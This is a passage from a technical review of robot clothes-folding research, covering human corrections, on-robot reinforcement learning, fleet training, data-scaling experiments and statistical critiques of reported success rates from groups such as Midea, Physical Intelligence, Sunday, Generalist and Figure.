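In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a way to collect such examples. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for the states that the policy actually reaches, and the new examples join the training set before the next round of training. Giving the right action at every instant is awkward for a person who is not controlling the robot. In the human-gated version, which Su and colleagues use, an operator watches the robot and takes over only when something goes wrong. They write the rule as

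$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(o_t) = g_t\,\pi_H(o_t) + (1-g_t)\,\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_H$ is the human and $g_t$ is a switch that the operator controls. When $g_t$ is 0 the policy moves the arms. When it is 1 the human has full control and steers the shirt back to a state from which the policy can carry on. The system saves only what the human did:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{int}} = \{(o_t, a_t^H) \mid g_t = 1\}, \qquad \mathcal{D} \leftarrow \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{int}}$$

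These corrections are added to the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the next round of post-training uses the same flow-matching objective. Operators intervene less often as the policy improves, so the intervention rate also indicates when to stop collecting corrections.

DeMaVLA was pretrained on about 5,000 hours of two-armed demonstrations. Post-training used only 37 hours of folding data, including both demonstrations and corrections: 21.9 for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3.0 for towels. The team collected corrections in that order and attributes the shrinking amounts to skills that carried over from one garment to the next.

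Corrections need some filtering. Yu and colleagues kept a chunk only if a human had supplied every action in it, and they discarded the start of each intervention, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly. They also found that training on corrections from one robot cut the success rate at assembling a stool from 63% to 2%, while corrections from four robots raised it to 80%. They suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

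### The four-garment test

Su and colleagues then tested whether one trained network could fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. Many earlier systems had used a separate policy for each. In each trial they dropped an item at random into a basket beside the table, and the robot had to take it out, spread it on the table and fold it. A trial counted as a failure if the robot took more than five minutes, if the garment fell off the table, or if the result did not meet the criteria for that garment. Each policy had 20 trials per garment, with two sets of items. Average times count every failure as five minutes.

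| Garment | π0 success | π0 time | DeMaVLA success | DeMaVLA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 90% | 1:55 | 95% | 2:15 |
| Skirt | 95% | 1:03 | 100% | 1:30 |
| Trousers | 65% | 3:01 | 75% | 3:01 |
| Towel | 55% | 3:44 | 100% | 2:26 |
| All four | 76.3% | 2:26 | 92.5% | 2:18 |

DeMaVLA succeeded in 74 of 80 trials and π0 in 61. The 95% Wilson intervals are 85% to 97% and 66% to 84%, so the overall difference is probably real. But towels account for nine of the 13 extra successes. On the other three garments, DeMaVLA succeeded in 54 of 60 trials and π0 in 50, a difference that could easily be chance. DeMaVLA was slower when both succeeded. Without the five-minute penalties, it took about 2 minutes 6 seconds per shirt, compared with about 1 minute 34 seconds for π0.

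The test cannot show which part of DeMaVLA made the difference, because the two policies differ in size, design and pretraining data. Su and colleagues list human corrections as part of DeMaVLA's method but describe the π0 baseline as fine-tuned on mixed demonstrations. π0 was also nearly two years old by then. In the same paper's simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, it came last of six models with 66%, while DeMaVLA scored 88% and the best of the other four scored 87%. A garment test against the model that scored 87% would have shown more about Midea's design.

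Combining the garments in training did not seem to hurt. A version of DeMaVLA trained only on shirts folded 20 out of 20, and the combined version folded 19. Performance was weakest on trousers, with 15 successes in 20 trials, though the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The 3.7 hours of trouser data may have been too little. Su and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining from 500 to 5,000 hours, which bears on how far data explains the gains.

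### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Human corrections have limits too. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6* that taking over is disruptive, that even skilled operators correct with uneven quality, and that corrections do little for subtler matters such as speed. Imitation can also be only as good as the people it copies. The paper addresses these limits with reinforcement learning on the real robot, using a method called RECAP. Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train the π\*0.6 policy, a successor to π0.

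An attempt at folding a shirt lasts minutes and is labeled only as a success or a failure, which makes it hard to tell which of the many movements deserve credit. To work this out, RECAP trains a second, smaller network, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how far the task is from completion. An attempt loses one point at every time step and takes a large penalty if it fails, so the value of an attempt that is going well is minus the number of steps remaining.

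The program can then grade any stretch of $N$ steps by asking whether the robot ended up closer to the finish than expected:

$$\text{Adv}_t = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

The advantage of a stretch of work is the reduction in the number of steps left, minus the number of steps taken. Suppose a shirt is 3,000 steps from completion, or one minute at 50 steps a second. If the robot makes ordinary progress over the next 50 steps, 2,950 remain and the advantage is zero. If it makes a neat fold and only 2,900 remain, the advantage is 3,000 − 2,900 − 50, or +50. If it drops a corner and 3,100 remain, the advantage is −150.

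RECAP compares each action's advantage with a threshold for the task and gives the action a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the operator knew better. The policy then trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an additional input, so it learns to tell good folding from clumsy folding. When the robot is deployed, the program always supplies the positive label.

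Reinforcement learning often works by making successful actions more probable, but an action's probability is hard to calculate for a flow-matching policy. Training with labels can keep the flow-matching objective unchanged. When Amin and colleagues ran two established alternatives on the same laundry data, both folded far fewer garments per hour than RECAP.

They tested RECAP on three versions of the laundry task:

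- T-shirts and shorts from a basket, with 200 seconds per item. Four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and over both rounds the number of items folded per hour rose by about 50%.
- Eleven types of item, including jeans, jumpers and socks, with 500 seconds each. The team measured results on the button-up shirt, one of the hardest. Learning from attempts and corrections on the robot more than doubled the hourly output and roughly halved the failures, but the success rate stayed below 90%.
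- One orange T-shirt, which always started flat in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot folded it collar up 97% of the time.

The collar test shows that practice can remove one specific bad habit, but it took 1,200 attempts, and people had to judge each one and reset the shirt for the next. The policy also explores very little. It mostly repeats what it already does with small random variations, so it may never find a better technique that no demonstrator used.

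### Pooling experience across a fleet

If practice takes thousands of attempts, many robots can share the work. In October 2026 Yu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, reported training one shared policy on up to 96 robots. The researchers started with π0, fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a task and then added human corrections. After that, the robots practiced without new demonstrations or corrections, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and monitored safety.

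The method has no value function. It trains only on successful attempts and uses failures to choose which parts of them to emphasise. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searches all the robots' successful attempts for the ten passages most similar in camera images and joint positions, and samples those passages more often in training. In one clothes-folding example, the right gripper missed the corner of a shirt as the robot tried to fold it in half. The search found the same step in successful attempts with shirts of other colours.

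The team tested each policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials on each. The results for clothes folding were:

| Stage of training | Robots collecting data | Successes in 120 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | – | 78 | 65.0% |
| Human corrections | 1 | 92 | 76.7% |
| Human corrections | 8 | 103 | 85.8% |
| Robots' own attempts | 4 | 100 | 83.3% |
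| Robots' own attempts | 8 | 113 | 94.2% |
| Robots' own attempts | 16 | 118 | 98.3% |

All three runs that trained on the robots' own attempts started from the policy with 103 successes. Training on attempts from four robots therefore brought no gain, while training on attempts from 16 removed most of the remaining failures. The Wilson interval for 118 successes out of 120 is 94% to 99.5%, above the starting policy's interval of 79% to 91%. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also supplied more data.

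Six people who steered the robot through the same task succeeded in 99 of 120 trials, or 82.5%. The final policy did better under the same rules, which would be hard to achieve with pure imitation. Yu and colleagues also ran their own version of RECAP, with one round of training, and it succeeded in 110 of 120 trials. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the intervals for the two methods overlap slightly and Physical Intelligence's version of RECAP uses more rounds and a value function with much broader training.

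A policy can get worse by imitating its own successes if they aren't chosen well. The team checked this on another task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, with 16 robots. The policy started with 95 successes in 120 trials. The full method raised this to 104, but when the program drew on successful attempts at random, it fell to 77.

The 96-robot run was also for phone packing, where the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. At most 16 robots worked on clothes. The clothes task was also much easier than DeMaVLA's. The T-shirt lay flat on the table at the start of every trial, and the folding sequence was fixed and took about 40 seconds. The policy was tested on two new robots, but with the same pink, green and blue shirts used in training. Yu and colleagues' 98.3% covers only folding a shirt that somebody has already spread out, while DeMaVLA's 92.5% includes getting the shirt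 out of the basket and flattening it.

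## How much of the improvement comes from more data?

To measure what extra data contributes, a team has to train the same policy on different amounts of data and keep everything else the same. Only a few teams have done this with cloth. Their results suggest that a robot can fold well in a familiar room without pretraining, and that large and varied pretraining data accounts for most of the improvement when the room and the garment are new. It is much less clear how many percentage points a given number of hours of data will add.

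### Ten times the data for one garment

Su and colleagues at Midea pretrained three versions of the DeMaVLA policy on 500, 2,500 and 5,000 hours of two-armed demonstrations. They post-trained each version on the same shirt-folding data and tested it under the rules of the four-garment test. The success rates were 55%, 70% and 100%, respectively.

With 20 trials per version, these rates mean 11, 14 and 20 successes, with Wilson intervals of 34% to 74%, 48% to 85%, and 84% to 100%. The first two intervals overlap so much that going from 500 to 2,500 hours may not have improved the success rate. The evidence that the last increase in data helped is stronger, because if the two versions trained on the most data were equally good, all six failures would come from the same version only about 2% of the time.

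The average time per shirt also fell, from 3 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 4 seconds, but that average counts each failure as five minutes. Successful folds took an average of about 2:24, 2:39 and 2:04 across the three versions, so the policy got faster at folding only between the second and third versions, if at all.

The experiment also doesn't show which hours of data mattered. DeMaVLA's pretraining demonstrations show two-armed robots folding, tidying, doing factory work and much else. Su and colleagues don't explain how they chose the smaller sets, so the 5,000-hour version may have had ten times as much folding data as the 500-hour version. In that case, the result shows the value of more folding data, which is less surprising than a benefit from general handling experience.

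### Familiar rooms and new ones

Sunday's test of ACT-2 separated two things that Midea's test mixed together. Sunday trained versions of the model on 0%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its pretraining data, then gave each the same post-training. It tested every version in familiar (in-domain) and new (out-of-domain) conditions, measuring each success rate over 50 attempts.

| Share of pretraining data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in new conditions |
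|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column hardly changes because post-training alone was enough for a robot to fold clothes where it had practised. In places where it had not practised, pretraining raised the success rate by 86 percentage points, and the first eighth of the pretraining data accounted for 76 of them. The later changes are too small to confirm with 50 attempts, since 45 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate between 79% and 96%.

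A likely reason is that a network trained on a small dataset can rely on incidental features of the recordings. If every shirt in the post-training data lies on the same grey bedspread, the network can find the hem by looking for the edge of the grey, and it will fail on a blue bedspread. In recordings from many homes, the bedspread varies, so the network has to find the hem from the shirt itself.

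Sunday concludes from the shrinking gap that once a model does as well in unfamiliar homes as in the company's own rooms, engineers can fix failures in-house and expect the fixes to hold elsewhere. That would make improvement much cheaper. But Sunday has not published how many hours of data it used for pretraining, or for the post-training that produced the 96%. "Little scale" therefore means no pretraining, and the post-training set could still be large.

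An older study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), shows that a narrow skill can transfer without an enormous dataset. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They varied the number of training objects and places from 1 to 32, and the number of demonstrations for each. Performance in new places or with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of training places or objects, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Using this finding, four people spent an afternoon collecting data in many places, with a different object in each. The resulting policies folded towels and unplugged chargers in new places about 90% of the time.

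So a team can get transfer for one short task by visiting a few dozen places. With pretraining, the team doesn't have to repeat the visits for every task, because varied experience from thousands of other activities carries over.

To test how far this goes, Sunday made four copies of its pretrained model and post-trained each on a single demonstration of a different folding technique. Each copy then used its new technique on a garment that was not in its demonstration. The result is striking, but Sunday doesn't report how many attempts the models made, and learning another way to fold is probably easier than learning to fold in the first place.

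Generalist, a company that trains robot models on recordings from wearable devices, has measured something similar over a wider range of tasks. In its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, a robot given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds per task, with no further training, succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. The tasks were short, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar, whereas a shirt takes a robot minutes. Generalist reports that more pretraining keeps making new tasks easier to learn and that it does not yet see where the trend levels off.

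### What a doubling is worth

Sunday also published formulas that relate data to success. It compared models trained on random samples of its data with models trained on higher-quality samples of the same size. For each, it reported the success rate and the validation loss, the model's average error on recordings kept out of training. The loss figures here are in thousandths.

| Share of data | Random sample: loss | Random sample: success | Better-quality sample: loss | Better-quality sample: success |
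|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 73.8 | 43.8% | 70.0 | 75.6% |
| 25% | 71.3 | 53.6% | 68.2 | 87.9% |
| 50% | 68.2 | 64.1% | 66.8 | 92.3% |
| 100% (full model) | 65.3 | 99.1% | 65.3 | 99.1% |

For random samples, Sunday fitted these two lines, where $D$ is the percentage of the data, $L$ the loss and $S$ the success rate in percent:

$$L = 84 - 9.5\log_{10} D, \qquad S = 500 - 6.2\,L$$

Doubling $D$ adds $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$ to its logarithm, so the loss falls by $9.5 \times 0.301 \approx 2.9$ and success rises by $6.2 \times 2.9 \approx 18$ points. For the better-quality samples, the lines are $L = 76 - 5.1\log_{10} D$ and $S = 420 - 4.9L$, so a doubling lowers the loss by about 1.5 and raises success by 7 or 8 points. Doubling good data helps less because success starts higher, leaving fewer failures to remove.

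Neither line can continue. Combining the two formulas for random samples gives

$$S = -20.8 + 58.9\log_{10} D$$

which predicts 97% for Sunday's full dataset and 115% for twice as much. No robot folds 115% of its shirts, so the curve has to bend as it nears 100%. The loss must flatten eventually too. Because people fold the same shirt in different ways, no amount of data will let a model predict exactly which movement a particular person makes next.

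Even within the measured range, the 18 points per doubling are an average that matches none of the steps. The three doublings of random data added about 10, 10 and 35 points. At half the data, the formula predicts 79%, but the measured rate was 64%. The last jump is suspiciously large, and the 99.1% it ends at comes from a different source, the company's main test of 785 folds. Sunday doesn't say how many attempts the other rates are based on, or whether the smaller models got as many rounds of post-training as the full one. If they didn't, some of the 35 points came from post-training.

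The two Sunday tests are also hard to reconcile. In new conditions, and with 12% of the data, the model succeeded in 90% of attempts in the first test, but in 43.8% or 75.6% in the second, depending on the sample. The conditions or the criteria must have differed, and Sunday doesn't explain how.

When success rates are close to 100%, it makes more sense to count failures. In the better-quality samples, failures fell from 24.4% to 12.1% with the first doubling of the data, to 7.7% with the second, and to 0.9% with the full dataset. If each further doubling halved failures, which is a rough guess, Sunday would need about three times as much data to cut its current failures to a third and reach the 99.7% success per garment that reliable basket-folding needs.

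Tripling a dataset of this kind takes a long time. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reported 270,000 hours of recordings and more than 10,000 new hours a week. At that pace, doubling the collection would take about half a year, and doubling it again would take roughly another year.

### Prediction error is not success

Many scaling curves in robotics track only the prediction error, which is cheap to measure because no robot has to move. Generalist found that the error on a task after post-training follows a power law in the amount of pretraining data $D$:

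$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each task, and doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. One of Generalist's curves covers a clothes-handling job that includes sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging garments in a real workplace. The company uses this curve to forecast the error at a billion recorded movements.

Other groups have found, as Sunday did, that models improve in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours of data. *EgoScale* (2026) reports an almost perfect line from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video, and that success on real robots improved along with it. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same pattern from 2,000 to 20,000 hours of two-camera recordings, but only for prediction error.

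A straight line and a power law are almost impossible to tell apart over a range this short. A power law drawn through the first and last of Sunday's random-sample losses predicts 70.8 and 68.0 for the two losses in between, and Sunday measured 71.3 and 68.2.

A low error is useful only if it goes with success, and the evidence on that is mixed. Sunday reports a strong correlation and suggests using the loss to choose between mixtures of data before running expensive robot tests. But in its own table, a model trained on a random half of the data succeeded 64.1% of the time, while one trained on a better-quality quarter succeeded 87.9% of the time, and both had a loss of 68.2. Loss tracked success well when Sunday added more data of the same kind, and poorly when the kind of data changed. The Tsinghua group had already found in 2024 that prediction error often didn't match how its robots performed,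 and it scored robot trials instead.

### Better data against more data

With one eighth of Sunday's data, the higher-quality sample gave 75.6% success and the random sample gave 43.8%. The higher-quality eighth also beat a random half, so choosing recordings well helped more than quadrupling their number. Sunday doesn't define "higher-quality", which makes the result hard for others to use. The advantage is also limited, because a company with a fixed collection can pick its best eighth only once, and after that it has to add weaker recordings or collect more good ones.

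Generalist reached a similar conclusion after comparing eight pretraining datasets from several suppliers. One supplier provided both open-ended activity data and more directed data. A model pretrained on both had a prediction error about 3% higher than a model pretrained on either alone, though it did better on a second measure of how well its movements matched people's.

Physical Intelligence has tested whether poor recordings make a model worse. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) graded the company's demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by neatness and speed, then trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of them, and on the full set. With ordinary training, adding the weaker demonstrations could make performance worse. When each recording was labelled with its speed, its quality on a five-point scale and any mistakes, performance kept improving as the dataset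 grew. The robot then runs with the top-quality label switched on, much as the RECAP method uses its "positive" label. Poor demonstrations are therefore useful training data as long as they are labelled as poor.

The variety of the data matters as well. Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data from one training run and a random 20% from another. On short tasks that the robot had not practised, such as wiping headphones with a cloth, removing the varied data hurt performance much more than removing random data.

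For these reasons, the total number of hours is a poor predictor of how a robot will perform. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used about 47,000 hours of data, nine times as many as DeMaVLA, but 22,000 of them were ordinary or first-person videos, which show what happens without recording the movements as robot commands. Its robot averaged 40% across three real tasks, including towel folding, with objects and backgrounds it had not seen before, compared with 23% for the best competing model.

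### Does cloth need more data than solid objects?

*GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how more data affects the handling of cloth and solid objects. The paper's model, from the Chinese company GigaAI, was pretrained on about 37,000 hours of data, of which about 20,500 came from real robots. The team kept the design fixed, trained versions on increasing portions of the robot data, and tested them on handling fruit and folding jumbled clothes. Fruit handling improved fairly smoothly. Folding depended much more sharply on the amount of data, staying unreliable at the smaller scales and then improving quickly.

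The team suggests that folding passes through a wider range of intermediate states, so the training data has to cover more of them. A simpler explanation is that folding a shirt takes many steps, and their success rates multiply. If a task has ten steps and the robot's reliability at each rises from 80% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. For a two-step task, the same improvement raises success from 64% to 90%. A long task will therefore seem to become possible suddenly even when the underlying skill grows steadily. Both explanations could be true, and GigaAI's test, with 10 to 20 attempts per setting, cannot show how much each contributes.

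*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment. It pretrained versions of one model on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of first-person human video, with each set containing the smaller ones. The robot data, the number of training steps and the demonstrations for post-training stayed the same. The success rate over four tasks, with 20 trials each, rose with every increase in video. This is good evidence that the video itself helped, although the tasks tested dexterous hands and not garment folding.

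### Folding on a robot with no folding data

More data can also mean data from other robots. Physical Intelligence collected most of its folding demonstrations on small, light arms and none on its pair of longer, heavier industrial UR5e arms. Ai and colleagues then tested π0.7 on folding a T-shirt with the UR5e arms, and it succeeded 80% of the time. A second model helped by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

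For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators each steered the same arms through the task three times without practice, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of experience with robots but had never folded a shirt on this one.

The policy did more than replay movements from the smaller arms. People steering those arms often tilt the gripper to pin the fabric against the table, while π0.7 grasped the shirt from straight above, which suits the larger arms. If this transfer proves reliable, a company could collect folding data on cheap robots and use it on expensive ones. However, the shirt lay flat at the start of every attempt, so the test did not include untangling. Operators with an hour's practice might well have outperformed the robot.

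### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Pretraining data varied | What stayed the same | Attempts behind each rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, shirts | 500 to 5,000 hours | Post-training data, test | 20 | 55%, 70%, 100% |
| Sunday, new conditions | 0 to 100% of an undisclosed total | Post-training procedure | 50 | 14% to 100% |
| Sunday, random samples | 12.5% to 100% of the same total | Not fully stated | Not stated | 43.8% to 99.1% |
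| Ye and colleagues, clothes and fruit | Portions of the robot data | Model design | 10 to 20 | Both rose, clothes more sharply |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, hand skills | 0 to 7,831 hours of human video | Robot data, training steps, demonstrations | 80 | Rose at every step |

Only the GigaWorld experiment explicitly fixed the number of training steps, and it didn't involve folding clothes. No published experiment combines a cloth task, a known number of hours of data, a fixed amount of training and enough attempts to measure the effect of each increase in data.

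### What else changed

The best-known improvement in the field came with GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026. It reached an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version with no pretraining. The dataset had grown from 270,000 hours to more than half a million. But Generalist also used more computation, improved the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra data helped.

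The averages don't include cloth either. They match the three tasks for which Generalist gives full figures: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding cardboard boxes and packing phones. For T-shirts, the company reports only that GEN-1 folded 86 in a row without help, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 96%. GEN-1 does show that recordings of people can replace most robot data. Its pretraining used no robot data, and each task then needed about one hour of it.

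Post-training can produce gains as large as those from pretraining. In the fleet experiment with π0, corrections and practice raised success at folding flat T-shirts from 65% to 98.3% with no change to the pretraining data. Generalist found that GEN-0 did best when trained on the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data, compared with 5.6 hours in its low-data test. Pretraining reduces the amount of task data a robot needs, but the highest success rates so far have come from using large amounts of both pretraining data and task data.

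Model design matters too. Ye and colleagues built their policy on three vision-language models. The version built on the smallest model folded shirts in 30% of attempts, and the two larger versions never succeeded. Changing how the action expert connects to the rest of the network also cut the rate from 30% to zero. Generalist, by contrast, found that one-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from new data early, while models with six or seven billion parameters kept improving. A scaling curve therefore describes one design, and another design trained on the same data may do far better or worse.

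Finally, teams have reasons to publish results that improve with more data. Sunday and Generalist sell robots or robot models, and an academic paper on scaling is easier to publish when scaling works. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), which reports consistent gains from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, is typical of the literature. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) reports an exception in an appendix. It trained policies on 0, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours of human video labelled with hand movements, and tested them on three tasks involving a mouse pad, headphones and a cup. Average success was 55%, 58%, 75% and 55%, respectively. On the cup task alone, success fell from 100% at 3,000 hours to 40% at 5,000, a drop too large to attribute to chance with 20 trials.

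That falling curve belongs to a method the paper argues against. With the researchers' own labelling of the same videos, success rose at every step and reached 85%. The pattern may be genuine, since hand labels from video are often inaccurate, but the researchers also had an incentive to report a decline for the rival method. Outside groups could check some of these claims by retraining the models. They can do this for at least one towel-folding model, SWAM, because Zhou and colleagues have released its data, code and weights.

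## How reliable are folding robots in homes, laundries and independent tests?

Three companies have reported success rates above 99% for their folding robots. Sunday's Memo folds clothes in homes, Dyna Robotics' machine folds napkins, and Gobano's folds towels. Figure's humanoid robot attempted three household chores in 30 homes it had never entered and finished 56% of them. Outside groups that trained an openly available model to fold clothes got success rates of 65% and 76% before adding their own improvements. Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests, though the robots differ too.

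### Sunday's 785 folds

In the July 2026 evaluation, Memo ran one version of the ACT-2 model throughout, in homes whose rooms and clothes had played no part in its task training. Sizes ran from XXS to 8XL. The clothes started in a crumpled pile on the bed, or in a basket on the bed or the floor, and the robot worked from either side of the bed or from its foot. Sunday left out socks, bras and underwear because people usually pair, sort or hang them instead of folding them. The results by garment were:

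| Garment | Attempts | Failures | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts | 312 | 3 | 99.0% | 2:15 |
| Shorts | 98 | 0 | 100% | 1:14 |
| Long-sleeved tops, thick | 85 | 0 | 100% | 2:22 |
| Trousers | 85 | 1 | 98.8% | 2:04 |
| Long-sleeved tops, thin | 79 | 0 | 100% | 2:44 |
| Leggings | 54 | 2 | 96.3% | 2:16 |
| Polo shirts | 46 | 0 | 100% | 2:19 |
| Blouses | 19 | 1 | 94.7% | 2:13 |
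| Sleeveless tops | 7 | 0 | 100% | 1:52 |
| All | 785 | 7 | 99.1% | 2:13 |

T-shirts make up 40% of the attempts, so the overall rate depends heavily on them. Leggings and blouses account for 9% of the attempts but three of the seven failures. Sunday suggests that blouses are harder because light, floppy fabric offers few stable features to grasp and align. With only 19 attempts, the true rate for blouses could be anywhere from 75% to 99%. If the measured rates held in a household whose laundry was half T-shirts, a quarter leggings and a quarter blouses, the robot would fold about 97% of garments successfully and would finish a basket of 20 without a failure only 57% of the time.

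The other breakdowns show little. All seven failures happened with the robot at the left or the foot of the bed, and none happened in 271 attempts from the right. If position made no difference, a split like this would occur by chance about one time in 20. Sunday published 18 such categories, so one odd pattern among them is not surprising.

The definition of success affects the rate more. On Sunday's five-star neatness scale, 574 of the 778 successful folds had no flaw, 191 had one and 13 had two. Counting only flawless folds as successes would have lowered the rate from 99.1% to 73%, and allowing one flaw would have made it 97.5%. Most owners would probably accept the one-flaw folds, so 99.1% is a fair figure for usable household laundry, but a shop that folds shirts for display would care more about the flawless rate.

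The times cover successful folds only and include the robot's own retries. A tenth of the folds took longer than 3 minutes 14 seconds.

### Why the interval may be too narrow

The 95% interval for Sunday's result, 98.2% to 99.6%, is valid only if the attempts are independent, and they probably aren't. Attempts in the same home share a bed, a lamp and a set of clothes, so a quilt that makes the cloth slide can affect every attempt made on it. The tenth attempt on that quilt adds less information than the first attempt in another home.

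Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each home supplies $m$ attempts, and $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes within a home are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then $n$ attempts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Sunday does not state how many homes or how many separate garments it used, so nobody outside can fill in the formula. Suppose there were 20 homes, with about 39 attempts each, and a mild correlation of 0.05. The 785 attempts would then be worth about 270, and the interval would widen to between 97.1% and 99.7%. At the lower end, a robot would get through a basket of 20 without a failure 56% of the time.

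Sunday calls the 785 "autonomous attempts" but does not explain how it treated runs that ended early, for instance because of a hardware fault. FlingBot and SpeedFolding excluded some such runs, which raised their reported success rates. Sunday has published a video of every attempt it counted. One annotator graded each video, a second reviewed the grade, and a review lead settled disagreements. Outsiders can check the grades against the videos, but not whether the set of videos is complete or how the company picked the homes.

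### What Sunday means by a Solve

Sunday proposes that companies stop quoting percentages alone and instead report a "Solve", which it defines as "reliable performance across a declared scope, at a stated adaptation cost". Performance covers success, quality and speed, and adaptation cost includes human intervention, new data and training. Before testing ACT-2, the company declared the scope and an adaptation cost of zero per home.

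Stating the scope and the cost improves on the usual practice because it lets readers distinguish 99% success in unfamiliar bedrooms from 99% success on one table with one towel. It also gives companies a reason to focus on fewer tasks. Sunday argues that a robot that does everything with 60% success may be less useful than one that does a few valuable jobs reliably.

The definition has gaps, though. It sets no minimum for "reliable", so a company can declare a Solve at whatever success rate it reached. The company also chooses which items count. Sunday's definition covers items that people commonly fold and whose folds annotators can grade consistently, so an item can be excluded because it is hard to grade. Towels appear in Sunday's demonstration videos but not among the nine tested types. Adaptation cost covers only what happens at each new home, not the earlier work of making the model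 reliable. According to 周, Sunday spent more than 4,400 hours testing its robots on over 2,000 different garments before sending them to customers.

Nothing in the standard requires an outside tester either. A company could meet it in full and still be the only witness.

### Twenty homes in the autumn of 2026

Sunday then chose 20 households from its waiting list, and the families used Memo themselves. Within 20 minutes of arriving, the robot had introduced itself and started on the laundry. Owners used an app to tell it how to sort more than 20 kinds of clothing into four piles, and the model took these preferences as input without further training. By the first report in December 2026, Memo had folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions over several weeks, or about 15 per session and 93 per home. No robot had a hardware failure. Sunday's website describes the trial as ongoing.

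The headline number, 99.8%, is the share of task time without teleoperation, not a success rate like July's 99.1%. If Memo folds 15 garments in 35 minutes and a remote operator spends one minute rescuing one of them, the session is 97% free of teleoperation, but the robot has folded only 14 of the 15 garments (93%) on its own. If it instead folded two shirts badly and nobody stepped in, the session would be 100% free of teleoperation.

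The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often people helped. At July's average of 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, 1,860 garments take about 72 hours, so the 0.2% of time spent on interventions is under nine minutes. 周 reports that interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, so there could have been three long ones, seventeen of 30 seconds each, or about fifty of ten seconds. If each intervention involved one garment, between 0.2% and 3% of garments needed help. July's 0.9% failure rate falls inside that range, so the beta is consistent with it but doesn't confirm it. The estimate excludes garments that the robot folded badly without calling for help.

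The 99.8% figure is useful for estimating labour. If operators work for 0.2% of the time that robots do, one person could in principle look after 500 robots, or perhaps 100 allowing for overlapping calls. That matters a good deal for the cost of the service and for whether the robot counts as autonomous.

The beta covered more garments than the July test, but it is weaker evidence for two other reasons. People on a waiting list for a home robot are probably more patient, and perhaps tidier, than people in general. Sunday also updated the software about once a week, so the trial did not test a single version of the robot. The beta's strength is that families, not engineers, decided what went in the basket and when.

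### Figure's thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published its own test in unfamiliar homes. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A new model, Helix 2.5, controlled a walking humanoid that had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary, gives the counts from Figure's chart, with 140 attempts at each chore. The comparison policy had the same design and chore training but was not pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday things.

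| Chore | What counted as finished | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Living room | 13 to 15 scattered toys in the basket | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 (56%) | 35 (8%) |

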